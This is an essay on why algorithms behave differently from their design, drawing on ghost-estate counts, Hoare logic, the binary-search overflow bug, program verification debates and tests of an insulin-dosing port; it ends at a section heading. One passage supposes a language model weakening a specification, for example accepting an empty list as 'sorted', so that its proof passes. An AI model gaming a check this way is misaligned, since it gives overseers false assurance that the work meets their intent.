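# The gap between what an algorithm is designed to do and what it does in practice

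## The steps between an algorithm's design and its effects

An algorithm is a set of defined steps that turns an input into an output. Examples include long division, the procedure a search engine uses to rank pages, and the procedure a tax office uses to pick returns to audit. Computers carry out algorithms as software, and the results can differ from what the people who commissioned the software wanted, such as a correct bill or an early warning. The design may leave out a case, a programmer may write a rule incorrectly, the data may be old, or people may use the system in ways nobody planned. Writers on software disagree about how much of this gap a careful reader could find in the program and how much appears only when the program is in use.

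In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms*, a working paper from the National University of Ireland Maynooth, the geographer Rob Kitchin (2014) reviewed six ways of studying an algorithm, from reading its source code to interviewing its designers. He gave two reasons why nobody can tell an algorithm's effects from its code. The first is that design and practice do not always correspond, because of "a lack of refinement, miscodings, errors and bugs". The second is that algorithms work together with data, other technologies and people, so their effects vary from place to place. He concluded that we can therefore know what difference algorithms make to everyday life only "by observing their work in the world under different conditions". Kitchin (2016) repeated both reasons and the conclusion word for word in the journal article of the same title, which came out in print in 2017.

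Kitchin stated the first reason in one sentence, without an example, but wrote more about context. Two researchers typed the same words into Google's search box from two locations and got different suggestions. Facebook's feed ordered posts by how each user had interacted with friends. A large company might run dozens of versions of an algorithm at once, so a user could get a different one five seconds later. Because examining a single version gives only a snapshot, Kitchin called for sets of comparative case studies, or a series of experiments with the same algorithm under different conditions.

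Both reasons count against reading only the code, but it is less clear whether they make observation the only route to knowledge. The working paper itself reports a dispute on this point. Nick Montfort and his co-authors held that code is ultimately understandable, because a program makes a computer behave in a certain way for some reason, and a patient reader can find it. The anthropologist Nick Seaver replied that the interesting object is usually a system of hundreds of algorithms, which many people have revised for different ends and probably no single programmer fully understands. Kitchin sided with Seaver. But the two sides are partly answering different questions. Reading a program can show which inputs it will reject, but finding out whether a benefits algorithm made claimants poorer requires evidence about the claimants that the code doesn't contain.

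### From intent to outcome

Angius, Primiero and Turner (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, use a scheme that Primiero proposed in 2016 to divide a computational system into six levels: intention, specification, algorithm, instructions in a programming language, machine code, and execution. Each level sets a task that the next can usually carry out in more than one way. For example, many algorithms can satisfy one specification, and many programs can express one algorithm. The scheme ends at execution, so a study of effects has to add two more steps: the decision somebody makes based on the output, and the outcome for the people affected.

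| Step | What it is | What can go wrong on the way to it |
|---|---|---|
| Design intent | What the people who commissioned or built the system wanted it to do, whether or not they wrote it down | They want incompatible things, or have not made up their minds |
| Specification | A written statement of what the program must do | The statement omits a case or misstates the intent |
| Algorithm | The steps meant to satisfy the specification | The steps give a wrong answer for some inputs |
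| Source code | Those steps in a programming language | A programmer translates a rule wrongly |
| Executable program | The machine code that a compiler produces from the source | The compiler has a defect, or somebody compiles an old copy |
| Running service | The program at work, with its settings, hardware and live data | A setting is wrong, a record is stale, a machine breaks down |
| Decision | What a person or another system does with the output | Staff misread the output, ignore it or trust it too far |
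| Outcome | What then happens to people | People respond in ways that nobody foresaw |

Kitchin described two of these steps as translations. The first turns a task into a structured recipe, and the second turns the recipe into code. He noted that some tasks cannot be turned into a recipe at all, and that others can be only in a badly oversimplified form.

The specification defines what counts as an error in the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes Turner's phrase that a specification has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact". If the program and the specification disagree, the program has to change, whereas a model that merely describes a system has to change when it doesn't match the system. Turner grants that this is an idealisation. Clients sometimes discover that the specification they approved was a poor account of what they wanted, and then they revise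 it. Until they do, a program can satisfy its specification completely and still not do what they want.

A bug is a defect in a design, program or configuration that can make the system do something other than what its specification requires. Miscoding is a kind of bug in which a programmer translates a rule, formula or category wrongly into code. A failure occurs when the running system visibly departs from what it should do. A bug may sit in a program for years without causing a failure, so a record without failures is weak evidence that a program has no bugs, unless the inputs so far have included the ones that would trigger a bug. Engineers who study dependability divide the process more finely. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, and Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience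 of Computing Systems* presents the three as a chain. When a fault is activated, it produces an error inside the system. The error propagates until it reaches the service as a failure, and that failure can be a fault for another system downstream.

Kitchin used "refinement" in its looser, everyday sense, in which a design lacks refinement when nobody has worked it out far enough to handle the cases it will meet. In computer science, refinement means turning a specification into code by steps that each preserve everything the specification requires, so even a poorly worked-out design can be refined without error.

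### Counting ghost estates

Kitchin's working paper has an example small enough to follow down the whole chain. Between 1991 and 2006 the number of households in Ireland grew by 440,437, while builders put up 762,631 housing units, according to Kitchin (2020), in *Ghost Estates*. After the crash of 2008 many new estates stood empty or half built, and people called them ghost estates. To count them from a property database, somebody has to decide how many houses make an estate and how large a share must be empty. Kitchin's rule was 10 or more houses, with over 50% of them vacant or under construction. For an estate of *n* houses, of which *e* are vacant or under construction, the program should count the estate when

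*n* ≥ 10 and *e*/*n* > 1/2.

*Unfolding mapping practices* (Kitchin, Gleeson and Dodge, 2012) recounts how Maynooth researchers developed the rule while writing a program to find ghost estates in GeoDirectory, a commercial register of Ireland's properties from the postal service and the state mapping agency. They started with a threshold of 25% and raised it to 30% after seeing the resulting map. On 25 January 2010, Kitchin was due to debate the housing minister and a builders' representative on live television that evening. The researchers raised the threshold to 50% because they expected property interests to attack the definition. The program found 621 ghost estates. A reader of the source code would have found the threshold but nothing about the debate, which supports Kitchin's remark that code yields little more than conjecture about its designers' intent.

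The four estates that follow are invented, and in each the problem occurs at a different step between the algorithm's design and its effects. The Irish record includes material to compare with each one.

The first case is an estate of nine houses, all of them empty. The share is 100%, but *n* is below 10, so the program leaves the estate out, as its specification requires. The design was not refined enough if the researchers wanted to find every place where people might end up living among abandoned houses, but leaving out very small estates may have been sensible if they wanted a figure that no builder could dispute. According to *Unfinished estates in post Celtic Tiger Ireland*, a Maynooth working paper, the government's own survey covered unfinished estates of two or more units, as well as estates completed from 2007 onwards with 10% or more of their units vacant. It would therefore include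 the nine houses if they were unfinished or completed from 2007 onwards. The program's cut-off probably mattered a good deal. In the breakdown published in *A Haunted Landscape* (Kitchin, Gleeson and colleagues, 2010), 282 of the 620 ghost estates had between 10 and 20 houses, so presumably many others had slightly fewer than 10.

An estate of twelve houses with six empty is exactly half empty, so the rule, which requires over half, excludes it. But the programmer has read "over 50%" as "at least half" and typed ≥ where the rule has >, so the program counts the estate. This is miscoding, and it is hard to find by testing because the two versions of the rule differ only when *e*/*n* is exactly one half, which cannot happen on an estate with an odd number of houses. A tester who tried only estates of 11, 13 and 15 houses would never see a failure.

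The real project was inconsistent about whether to count estates at exactly 50%. In the text of their article, Kitchin and colleagues define a ghost estate as one where "at least a half" of the units are unoccupied or under construction, but the heading on their map has "greater than 50%". The press announcement, Maynooth University's *Ghost estates in Ireland*, has "more than 50 percent" near the top and "50% or more" above the list of counties. Using ≥ is correct under "at least a half" but a bug under "more than 50 percent", so nobody can call the program miscoded until someone settles which wording is the specification.

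The third estate has twenty houses. The register lists eleven as empty, but it is out of date, and only eight are. The program therefore computes a vacancy rate of 55% and counts the estate, although the true rate is 40%. The rule and the code are both correct, so someone has to go and look at the houses to find the error.

Kitchin and colleagues at Maynooth knew that the register's compilers collected data only twice a year in towns and once a year in the country, so some of the "empty" units would have sold. After visiting 60 of the estates, however, they thought the larger error was that their method under-counted, because the register was slow to record vacancy. The government survey of October 2010 fits that judgement, since 777 of its estates met the ghost-estate criteria, a quarter more than the program had found, although some of the increase may reflect nine months of real change.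 Years later the same register, GeoDirectory, badly over-counted vacancy in one part of South Dublin. The Irish Times' *Number of vacant homes in Dublin* reported that the register showed 599 vacant properties there, while the council, after desk checks and drive-by inspections, put the real number at about 56. Part of that gap was a matter of definition, because the 599 included new developments under construction, which Kitchin's rule would count anyway. Even so, the gap is good evidence for Kitchin's insistence on testing under different conditions, because the 60 site visits in 2010 could not have shown how far to trust the register in Dublin after the slump.

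For the last case, suppose the state starts paying a grant to the builder of every estate on the list. One builder has twenty houses, nine of them empty, which is 45%. He leaves two occupied houses on the register as "under construction", the share rises to 55%, and he collects the grant. The false entries look like the stale ones on the third estate, but they exist because of the count. A check of the register the year before the grant would not have found them. Another builder might start a tenth house beside nine empty ones. Then every record is true, but the list has changed the housing it was supposed to describe. Kitchin describes this sort of thing when he writes that users rework an algorithm's intent, citing people who try to game Google's page ranking.

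Ireland did attach money to a list of this kind, exempting households on listed unfinished estates from a property charge. The problem there was the definition, and there is no sign of cheating. MerrionStreet.ie's *Hogan publishes list of estates eligible for exemption from local property tax* (2013) reports that the first waiver covered 1,322 developments and about 43,000 households, while the exemption from the tax that followed covered 421 developments and about 5,100 households. The minister credited progress on the estates as well as a "more objective approach to categorisation". The Irish Times' *Where are our ghost estates?* attributes the fall in the official total of unfinished estates to 1,770 mainly to a change in the definition, which no longer included estates whose only problem was vacancy, so an estate could drop out of the statistics without any of its houses changing hands.

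### Three claims about one program

Someone who says the ghost-estate program "works" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

One claim is that the code counts an estate exactly when *n* ≥ 10 and *e*/*n* > 1/2. Reading the code or a mathematical proof can support this claim. If it is true, it holds for every possible entry in the register, including estates that nobody has built yet. Kitchin's conclusion does not extend to this step. We know that the rule will never count a nine-house estate, and watching the program run would not tell us anything more about that.

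One claim about the output is that the estates on the list really are more than half empty. Whether it is true depends on the register as much as on the code, so testing it requires a running system and an independent check of the houses. The inspectors' findings apply primarily to the areas and dates they covered.

An algorithm's effect is the difference between an outcome and what it would have been without the algorithm or with another one. Kitchin and colleagues report that the media covered their research on ghost estates over 300 times, and they credit the maps with contributing to a new government programme. The government did announce a national survey within months of the map. But by then a second university had independently replicated the team's estimate of vacant housing, the banks were failing, and the estates were visible from the road, so the ministry might have ordered a survey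 anyway. Observing Ireland in 2010 cannot settle this, because it shows only what happened with the map. The experiments Kitchin recommended would not settle it either if they vary only the conditions. Isolating the map's contribution would require varying the algorithm under the same conditions.

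## What a proof about a program settles

*10 PRINT CHR$(205.5+RND(1)); : GOTO 10* (Montfort, Baudoin and colleagues, 2013) is the most direct challenge to Kitchin's view that we learn what algorithms do only by observing them. The book spends some 300 pages on a one-line program that owners of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s, could type in and run. RND(1) gives a random number between 0 and 1. Adding 205.5 gives a number between 205.5 and 206.5, CHR$ ignores the fraction, and the computer prints character 205 or 206, which on that machine are diagonal strokes leaning opposite ways. GOTO 10 makes the computer repeat this, and the strokes form a maze that scrolls up the screen until somebody stops the program.

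A reader who knows these rules can tell, without running the program on a Commodore, that it will never print a vertical line. Montfort and colleagues call the working of code "knowable" in this sense, and they think this kind of reading bears on social questions too. To understand redlining, the practice of refusing credit to residents of certain areas, researchers might have to study the code a bank uses to approve mortgages as well as the neighbourhoods.

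The reader has to know the machine as well as the text, though. Kitchin notes that when Montfort and colleagues wrote the same one-line algorithm in other languages and ran it on other hardware, the outcomes differed slightly. Some facts are also easier to get by watching the program run than by calculating, such as that the maze takes about fifteen seconds to fill the screen.

Kitchin quotes Seaver's objection that real systems have "hundreds of hands reaching into them, tweaking and tuning". In *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver later recalled a saying among programmers that software takes the shape of the organisation behind it, so that four groups working on a compiler will produce a compiler with four passes. Someone could explain every line of that compiler without finding out why it had four passes, so there is a limit to what we can learn about a program's history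 from its code. The objection is weaker when applied to knowing what the compiler does, because it depends on how much one person can hold in mind, and computer scientists have known since the 1960s how to prove things about a large program one piece at a time.

### Preconditions, postconditions and refinement

In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), Hoare wrote that programming is an exact science because we can in principle work out from a program's text, by deduction alone, "all the consequences of executing it in any given environment". In his notation, P{Q}R means that if the precondition P holds before the program Q starts, the postcondition R will hold when Q finishes. Q is correct with respect to P and R if this statement is true.

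Hoare's example divides *x* by *y*, both whole numbers that may not be negative, by repeated subtraction. Set a remainder *r* to *x* and a quotient *q* to 0. As long as *y* ≤ *r*, subtract *y* from *r* and add 1 to *q*. For 17 divided by 5, *r* runs through 17, 12, 7 and 2 while *q* runs through 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the answer is 3 with remainder 2. Hoare wanted to show that the program always ends with

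*x* = *r* + *y* × *q* and *r* < *y*.

At the start *r* = *x* and *q* = 0, so the equation holds. Suppose it holds before some pass through the loop. The pass replaces *r* by *r* − *y* and *q* by *q* + 1, and since

(*r* − *y*) + *y* × (*q* + 1) = *r* + *y* × *q*,

the equation still holds afterwards, and so it holds after any number of passes. The loop stops only when *y* ≤ *r* is false, which gives *r* < *y*. This covers every pair of numbers, and no list of trial divisions could do that.

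If *y* is 0, subtracting it leaves *r* unchanged, so the loop never stops. The theorem is still true, because it only covers the result if the program finishes. Hoare pointed out that his rules gave no basis for proving that a program terminates, so anyone who needs that guarantee has to prove it separately.

His rule of composition builds large proofs out of small ones. If one piece of a program guarantees what the next piece needs as its precondition, running them in sequence guarantees the later piece's postcondition. This answers part of Seaver's objection, because nobody has to understand the whole program, and a programmer can swap any piece for another that meets the same conditions without reopening the rest of the proof. But each of the hundreds of people who change the program would have to supply a proof with every change, and few companies work that way.

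In computer science, the idea of refinement builds on two further rules of Hoare's. A program that works for every input satisfying P also works for any narrower set of inputs, and a program that guarantees R also guarantees whatever R implies. So one specification refines another if it accepts at least the same inputs and guarantees at least as much about the outputs. In symbols, (P′, R′) refines (P, R) when P implies P′ and, for inputs that satisfy P, R′ implies R.

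Suppose a specification requires a routine to take an ascending list that contains a certain key and return a position where the key appears. The search routine in Java's standard library also accepts lists without the key, and for those it returns a negative number that encodes where the key would belong. Its specification refines the simpler one, because anyone relying on the simpler one still gets what they expect. A routine that worked only on lists without repeated entries would not satisfy the simpler specification, which allows repeats. If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A, so a programmer can prove each step from specification to code separately. Apt and Olderog's survey of Hoare's logic includes a section on "programming from specifications".

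### The bug in binary search

That Java routine contained a bug for about nine years. It uses binary search, which looks at the middle entry of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats, so searching a billion entries takes about thirty steps. Bloch (2006), who wrote the routine, described the bug in *Extra, Extra*. As a new doctoral student, he had watched Jon Bentley ask a class to write a binary search, and most of the class got it wrong. Bentley's version in his book *Programming Pearls* had the same bug as the Java routine, even though it came with a proof of correctness and tests.

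Both men computed the middle position as

mid = (low + high) / 2,

which is right for the whole numbers of mathematics. Java's ordinary whole numbers have 32 bits and stop at 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. Let low be 1.2 billion and high 1.5 billion. Their sum, 2.7 billion, does not fit, so the computer in effect subtracts 2³² and gets −1,594,967,296. Half of that is −797,483,648. No list has an entry at a negative position, and Java stops with an error. In C the consequences are unpredictable.

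The false premise was that computer addition always gives the same result as ordinary arithmetic. Bentley described the line as taking the average of two positions, rounded down, but it does so only when their sum is small enough for the computer to represent. Hoare had addressed this problem in 1969. He listed three things a machine might do when a sum is too large: never complete the operation, return the largest number it can represent, or wrap round. Each has its own axiom, and a programmer whose proof uses one has to state it among the preconditions for using the program. If Bentley had done this, his precondition would have limited the list to 2³⁰ entries, about 1.07 billion, because two positions in such a list add up to no more than 2³¹ − 2. Bloch puts the danger at 2³⁰ entries or more, but it actually begins at 2³⁰ + 1. The restriction would have affected nobody when the book came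 out. Bloch says lists of that length were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006.

One fix is to compute low + (high − low) / 2, which gives 1.35 billion in the example, and no intermediate value exceeds high. Bloch's first fix for C was flawed because it added two signed numbers, and the C standard leaves the result undefined if such a sum overflows. Antoine Trux of Nokia pointed this out, and Bloch corrected it in 2008.

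Bloch concluded that proving a program correct is not enough and that we have to test it too. His example supports this less than it seems to. Bentley did test his program, and a test could have exposed the bug only with a list of more than a billion entries. In 1986, few people had a machine large enough to run the failing case, but an attempted proof that used the rules of 32-bit addition would have failed at the midpoint calculation. Trux's objection also rested on the text of the standard and needed no crash. Still, Sun, the company behind Java, finally learned of the bug because somebody's program crashed, after readers had missed it for twenty years.

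### Rice's theorem

The mathematician H. G. Rice proved in a 1953 paper that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it is correct. Rice's theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on the outputs programs give for their inputs.

The proof of one case is short. Suppose we had a checker that could tell whether any given program counts ghost estates correctly. For any program M and any input, we could write a new program that runs M on that input, discards the result, and then counts ghost estates by a method we know to be right. The new program is a correct counter if M finishes, and otherwise it never starts counting. The checker would therefore tell us whether M finishes on that input, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do for every program and input.

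The theorem applies only to a single method that must answer correctly for all programs. It doesn't affect proofs about particular programs, such as Hoare's proof about division. It also leaves room for a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", or one that rejects all bad programs along with some good ones. A computer can still check a finished proof about a program line by line, by confirming that each step follows a rule. The theorem doesn't apply to a program's text either, so any text editor can find out whether the ghost-estate code contains ≥ where it should have >.

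Strictly, it also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle we could find out whether a program halts by running it until it halts or a state repeats. But a single kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, so this is impractical.

Observing a program does not overcome the limit that Rice's theorem describes, although people sometimes take the theorem as an argument for observation. If a program has run for a year without finishing, we still do not know whether it will finish tomorrow.

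### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American missile-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, signalled that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up its own signals bouncing off the rising moon. The officers who assessed the threat did not believe the warning, because the system was new, relations with Moscow were not especially tense, and Khrushchev was in New York.

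Smith (1985) argued in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher at Xerox, was speaking to a congress of physicians against nuclear war. He noted that people who build such systems first form a model of the part of the world that concerns them, leaving out most of its details. They then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof shows that anything obeying the program will satisfy the specification. It does not cover the relation between the model and the world, and Smith held that no theory of that relation existed. The program at Thule did nothing wrong by the standards of its model, which left out the moon.

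Smith found it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call a program correct because it has been proved to meet its specification, and proposed the term "relative consistency" instead. In his example, somebody wants a program that factors a number C, and specifies that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. They prove that their program meets the specification and try it on 14, expecting 2 and 7, but it returns 1 and 14. They amend the specification to exclude 1, and a new program returns −1 and −14. Both programs meet their specifications, so the mistake is in the specifications, and refining them into programs step by step would have preserved it.

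It may be unclear whose intention a specification should capture. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes that to mean a strong defence, the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons, and eventually a technician writes code that responds to the difference between two volts and four. A proof can show that the technician's code does what the technician's instructions require.

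Smith applied the same reasoning to simulation, so testing in a simulator can't replace proof as a way around the problem. Engineers also build a simulator from a model, and if they left the moon out of the specification, they will probably leave it out of the simulator. Only use in the real setting tests the model against the world. Bicyclists find gaps of this kind at automatic traffic lights, where the detectors under the road respond to metal and a bicycle contains too little to trigger them. Smith therefore thought a proof was "at best added insurance" on top of experience in real use, and he noted that a system for fighting a nuclear war would, one hopes, never get that experience.

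*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) makes Smith's point more exact by distinguishing two kinds of specification for a program that helps a control tower land aircraft. An illocutionary specification relates the program's outputs to its inputs. For example, it might require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. Whether the program meets this specification is purely a mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, pilots obeying instructions and the absence of any aircraft that isn't using the system. McCarthy borrowed the terms from philosophers who distinguish giving an order from getting somebody to obey it. A proof of safe landing requires a mathematical theory of all these things, and is only as reliable as that theory is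 accurate.

McCarthy's distinction also suggests that Smith dismissed proof a little too quickly. Smith saw no reason to believe that a formal specification and proof would have revealed the oversight about the moon in 1960. If the specification had described only radar patterns, he was surely right. But if the designers had tried to prove that the alarm sounds only for missiles, they would have needed a premise such as "nothing else in the sky returns a signal like this", and an astronomer who read it might have objected. Smith himself allows that attempts at proof often reveal errors because they force people to spell out the model. A proof cannot check its own premises, but writing one produces a list of them that other people can check.

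### Fetzer and the verification researchers

De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) argued that proofs about programs can't earn the trust that mathematical proofs do. Mathematicians trust a theorem because their colleagues read the proof and try to find fault with it, but proofs about programs are too long, dull and numerous for anyone to read. *Program Verification*, by the philosopher Fetzer (1988), came three years after Smith's paper and caused much more trouble. Fetzer agreed with the 1979 paper's conclusion but not its reason. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine causes physical events, which we know about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. He concluded that complete reliability through verification "is not even a theoretical possibility".

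In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused the editors of failing in their duty by printing it. They said that nobody in the field claimed an absolute guarantee about a program running on hardware, and that researchers had already applied formal verification to compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer, who called them "The Gang of Ten", answered that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had claimed such a guarantee, and that those compilers and chips were physical things too, so the same doubt applied to them. He denied having called verification useless, and said he had meant that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees what a program will do.

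Calmer correspondents came closer to agreeing with Fetzer than the letter would suggest. The logician Jon Barwise reviewed the quarrel for mathematicians in 1989, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He reports that William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young described their aim as highly accurate prediction rather than certainty, and argued that a physical logic gate differs too little from its mathematical counterpart for the gap to matter. John Dobson and Brian Randell told the verifiers that they had oversold verification, and told Fetzer that he had confused the reasons why a program works with reasons for believing that it does. Barwise thought many of the disputants had mistaken a model for the thing it models. A proof is about a mathematical model of the computer, and it applies to the physical machine to the extent that the model fits, as in any applied mathematics.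 Models of computers fit unusually well. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, proposes using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for what runs on a device, and uses this distinction to rebut a well-known claim that verification is impossible.

A misquotation by Barwise shows how easily the two are confused. He quoted Hoare's sentence about programming as an exact science but left out the words "in any given environment". Richard Dudley, a mathematician at MIT, wrote in to complain. Barwise replied that an ellipsis had dropped out of his draft, and that the missing phrase was ambiguous. If Hoare meant the computer's physical surroundings, Barwise said, then Fetzer was right and no proof is possible. If he meant a mathematical description of them, a proof is possible, and its usefulness depends on how accurate the description is.

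So Fetzer was right that a proof about a program can't guarantee what a physical machine will do, but machine faults seldom cause trouble in practice. McCarthy observed that we would be much better off if they were the usual reason programs went wrong. Barwise, like Smith, located the trouble in a system's users and surroundings, and thought that compared with modelling those, modelling a computer or the solar system "is a piece of cake". The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, one of the ten signatories, eventually took a view much like Smith's. In a later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

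### Hunting for bugs in verified software

Philosophers can show that a gap exists between a proof and a running system, but it takes experiments to find out how many bugs get through. Compilers are a good test case because a faulty one can silently turn correct source code into a wrong program. (A compiler fault was one cause of a spell of poor answers from Anthropic's AI model Claude in 2025.) For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) built Csmith, a tool that writes random, valid C programs, and spent three years running compilers on its output, a method called fuzzing. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

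One of those compilers was CompCert, whose developers had written a machine-checked proof that the code it generates behaves as the source does. The proof did not cover every part of the compiler. The Csmith team found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which transforms and optimises a program between reading the source and emitting machine instructions. All the other compilers had bugs there. As of early 2011, the version of CompCert under development was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year). The team did catch every compiler producing wrong code at some point, so earlier versions of CompCert must have had such errors outside the middle end.

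This is strong evidence because the researchers tested verified and unverified compilers in the same way. The proof had predicted where there would be no bugs, and people with every incentive to find some there looked hard and found none. In 2019 the passage about CompCert appeared on the blog of Richard Lipton, co-author of the 1979 attack on verification, in a post called *A clever way to find compiler bugs*, under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen". Six CPU-years without a failure is not a proof, though, and a fuzzer tries only the kinds of program it was written to generate. The blog post also links to a piece by John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, on how to stop such tools from "looking only where the light is good".

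The results were less favorable for distributed systems, in which networked computers must keep their records consistent even when some of them crash. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each with a machine-checked proof of its implementation. Code review and testing found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers, and others gave clients wrong results.

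MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, describes where bugs can enter a verified system. The program relies on an operating system to send its packets, and nobody has proved that the operating system behaves as the proof requires. If the proof assumes that each message arrives whole or not at all, and the operating system delivers one in two halves, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. Bugs can also be in the tools, such as the verifier that checks the proof, or in the way somebody runs them. The specification may also require too little. An example from the notes is whether it requires the system to carry out each request at most once. If it doesn't, a bank's server could satisfy it and still debit a customer twice when a message is repeated.

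All of these lie at the edge of the proof or outside it, which agrees with the pattern in CompCert. The count of sixteen is hard to interpret because it covers only what one team found in three research systems, and the distributed-systems study, unlike the compiler study, has no comparison for how many bugs there would have been without the proofs. Fonseca and colleagues do establish that a system with a machine-checked proof can still crash or give wrong answers, and that a tester with limited time should start at the edge of the proof.

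In many projects the proof stops even earlier, at the design. Raft, a widely used procedure by which a group of servers agrees on a single order of events, has a formal specification against which people can check its logic, but programmers write their own versions of it by hand. In 2026 Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* described what can go wrong between that specification and production code. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in the answer, but it credits the formal work and expects that the implementations would have had many orders of magnitude more bugs without a specification. That figure is a guess. It is easier to accept Antithesis' other point, that Raft's specification covers the core of the procedure and no step-by-step refinement connects it to the code, so each implementation is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever wrote it. Antithesis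 applies this to both human programmers and large language models.

### When nobody reads the proof

A language model can also write the proof, which revives the complaint of De Millo and colleagues in a new form, since nobody is going to read tens of thousands of lines of machine-written argument about a file server. This matters little for the proof itself. McCarthy recalled that people expected from the beginning that such proofs would be too long and dull to check by hand, and that the plan was always for a computer to check them. A checker tests every step against fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it. McCarthy also considered whether the checker itself might be faulty, but this did not worry him much. The checker is one program used for many proofs, so it is worth a great deal of human care.

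A checker cannot verify that the specification itself is right, because it has nothing to compare the specification with. Suppose we ask for a program that sorts a list, together with a proof that its output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and the proof is very short. Nobody intends this, but a model that searches for any program it can prove correct may well produce it. Smith wrote that when a proof fails, human programmers usually have to adjust both the program and the specification until the two agree. If a language model is allowed to change both, weakening the specification may be the easiest way to make the proof succeed.

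So people still have to do the reading that De Millo and colleagues wanted, but for a page or two of specification and its assumptions instead of the whole proof. McCarthy advised writing redundant specifications, so that a mistake in one is likely to conflict with another. For sorting, a second requirement would be that the output contains the same entries as the input, each the same number of times. The MIT notes mention testing the specification on cases where a person already knows what the answer should be. If Smith's programmer had asked whether the specification accepted 1 and 14 as an answer for 14, it would have failed that test before anyone wrote the program.

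## Experiments that compare a running system with a reference

Proving a program correct requires a complete specification, which most programs don't have. Many can instead be compared with a reference, such as an earlier version, a rival program for the same job, or a published original. A conformance test gives the program and the reference the same inputs and counts how often their outputs disagree. Yang and colleagues gave several compilers the same programs, compared the results, and found compilers that produced wrong code.

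The number of differences found between a running system and its reference depends on which inputs the tester chooses and how large a difference must be to count. A difference does not show which of the two is wrong, and if both make the same mistake, the comparison will not reveal it.

### Two versions of an insulin program

An automated insulin delivery system reads a person's glucose level from a sensor, works out a dose and sends it to an insulin pump. The developers of Trio, an open-source system of this kind, ported its dosing algorithm, oref, from the programming language JavaScript to Swift. In *A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, Screven, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe how they checked the new version against the old one.

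The researchers used shadow execution, running a second version of a program on live inputs without letting its outputs take effect. From March to December 2025, the systems of eight Trio users ran both versions each time they called the algorithm, but only the JavaScript version influenced the dose. When the two results differed by more than a set tolerance, the researchers recorded all the inputs so they could replay the case later.

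| Module | What it computes | Runs | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| iob | Insulin still active in the body | 328,146 | 1,420 (0.43%) |
| autosens | How strongly the user is currently responding to insulin | 29,527 | 360 (1.22%) |
| determineBasal | The dose | 184,765 | 134 (0.07%) |
| meal | How a meal's carbohydrates are being absorbed | 194,042 | 17 (0.01%) |

The two versions disagreed in 1,931 of 736,480 runs, or about one in 380. Most of the differences were small, but in 95 of the iob mismatches, one version calculated a positive net insulin on board (an excess) and the other a negative one (a shortfall). The algorithm adds insulin when this figure is negative, so if the negative figure is wrong, the user may get too much.

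Screven and colleagues had found eight bugs in the Javascript iob module. To find what caused the mismatches, they replayed the recorded inputs through intermediate versions, each with one bug or a group of bugs corrected. One bug accounted for 99.7% of the iob mismatches, all of the meal mismatches and 73% of the autosens mismatches. The bug was that the function splitTimespan sometimes dropped events from the pump's record, and the program then calculated as if the pump had kept delivering insulin at its scheduled background rate.

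In one case the researchers traced, the missing event was an order to stop background insulin, so the Javascript version counted insulin that the user never received. This made the user seem less responsive to insulin, and the Javascript version estimated their sensitivity ratio at 0.95, while the Swift version estimated 0.73 (a lower ratio means a stronger response). When the researchers simulated the next 24 hours, the Javascript version gave an extra half unit of insulin that the Swift version did not.

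In this comparison, the fault was in the reference. A tester who assumed the Javascript version was correct would have reported the Swift port as defective, and a programmer might have changed the port to match, making it lose pump records too.

Other mismatches involved no mistake in the logic. One piece of the code rounds the current background rate *r* to a rate that the pump can deliver, and leaves the pump alone if the rounded rate is within 20% of the old one:

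keep *r* if 0.8*r* ≤ round(*r*) ≤ 1.2*r*; otherwise set the pump to round(*r*).

Suppose a pump moves in steps of 0.1 units an hour and *r* is 0.15. The Swift version uses exact decimal arithmetic, so 0.15 is 1.5 steps, which rounds up to 2 steps, or 0.2 units an hour. Javascript stores both numbers as binary fractions that are slightly off, so 0.15 divided by 0.1 comes out as 1.4999999999999998, which rounds down to 1 step, or 0.1 units an hour. Both results lie outside the band from 0.12 to 0.18, so both versions reset the pump, but the Swift version sets it to twice the rate. This pump is invented, but Screven and colleagues did see differences of 20% or more from this piece of code, even though the formula is the same in both programs.

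### Why correcting a bug can do harm

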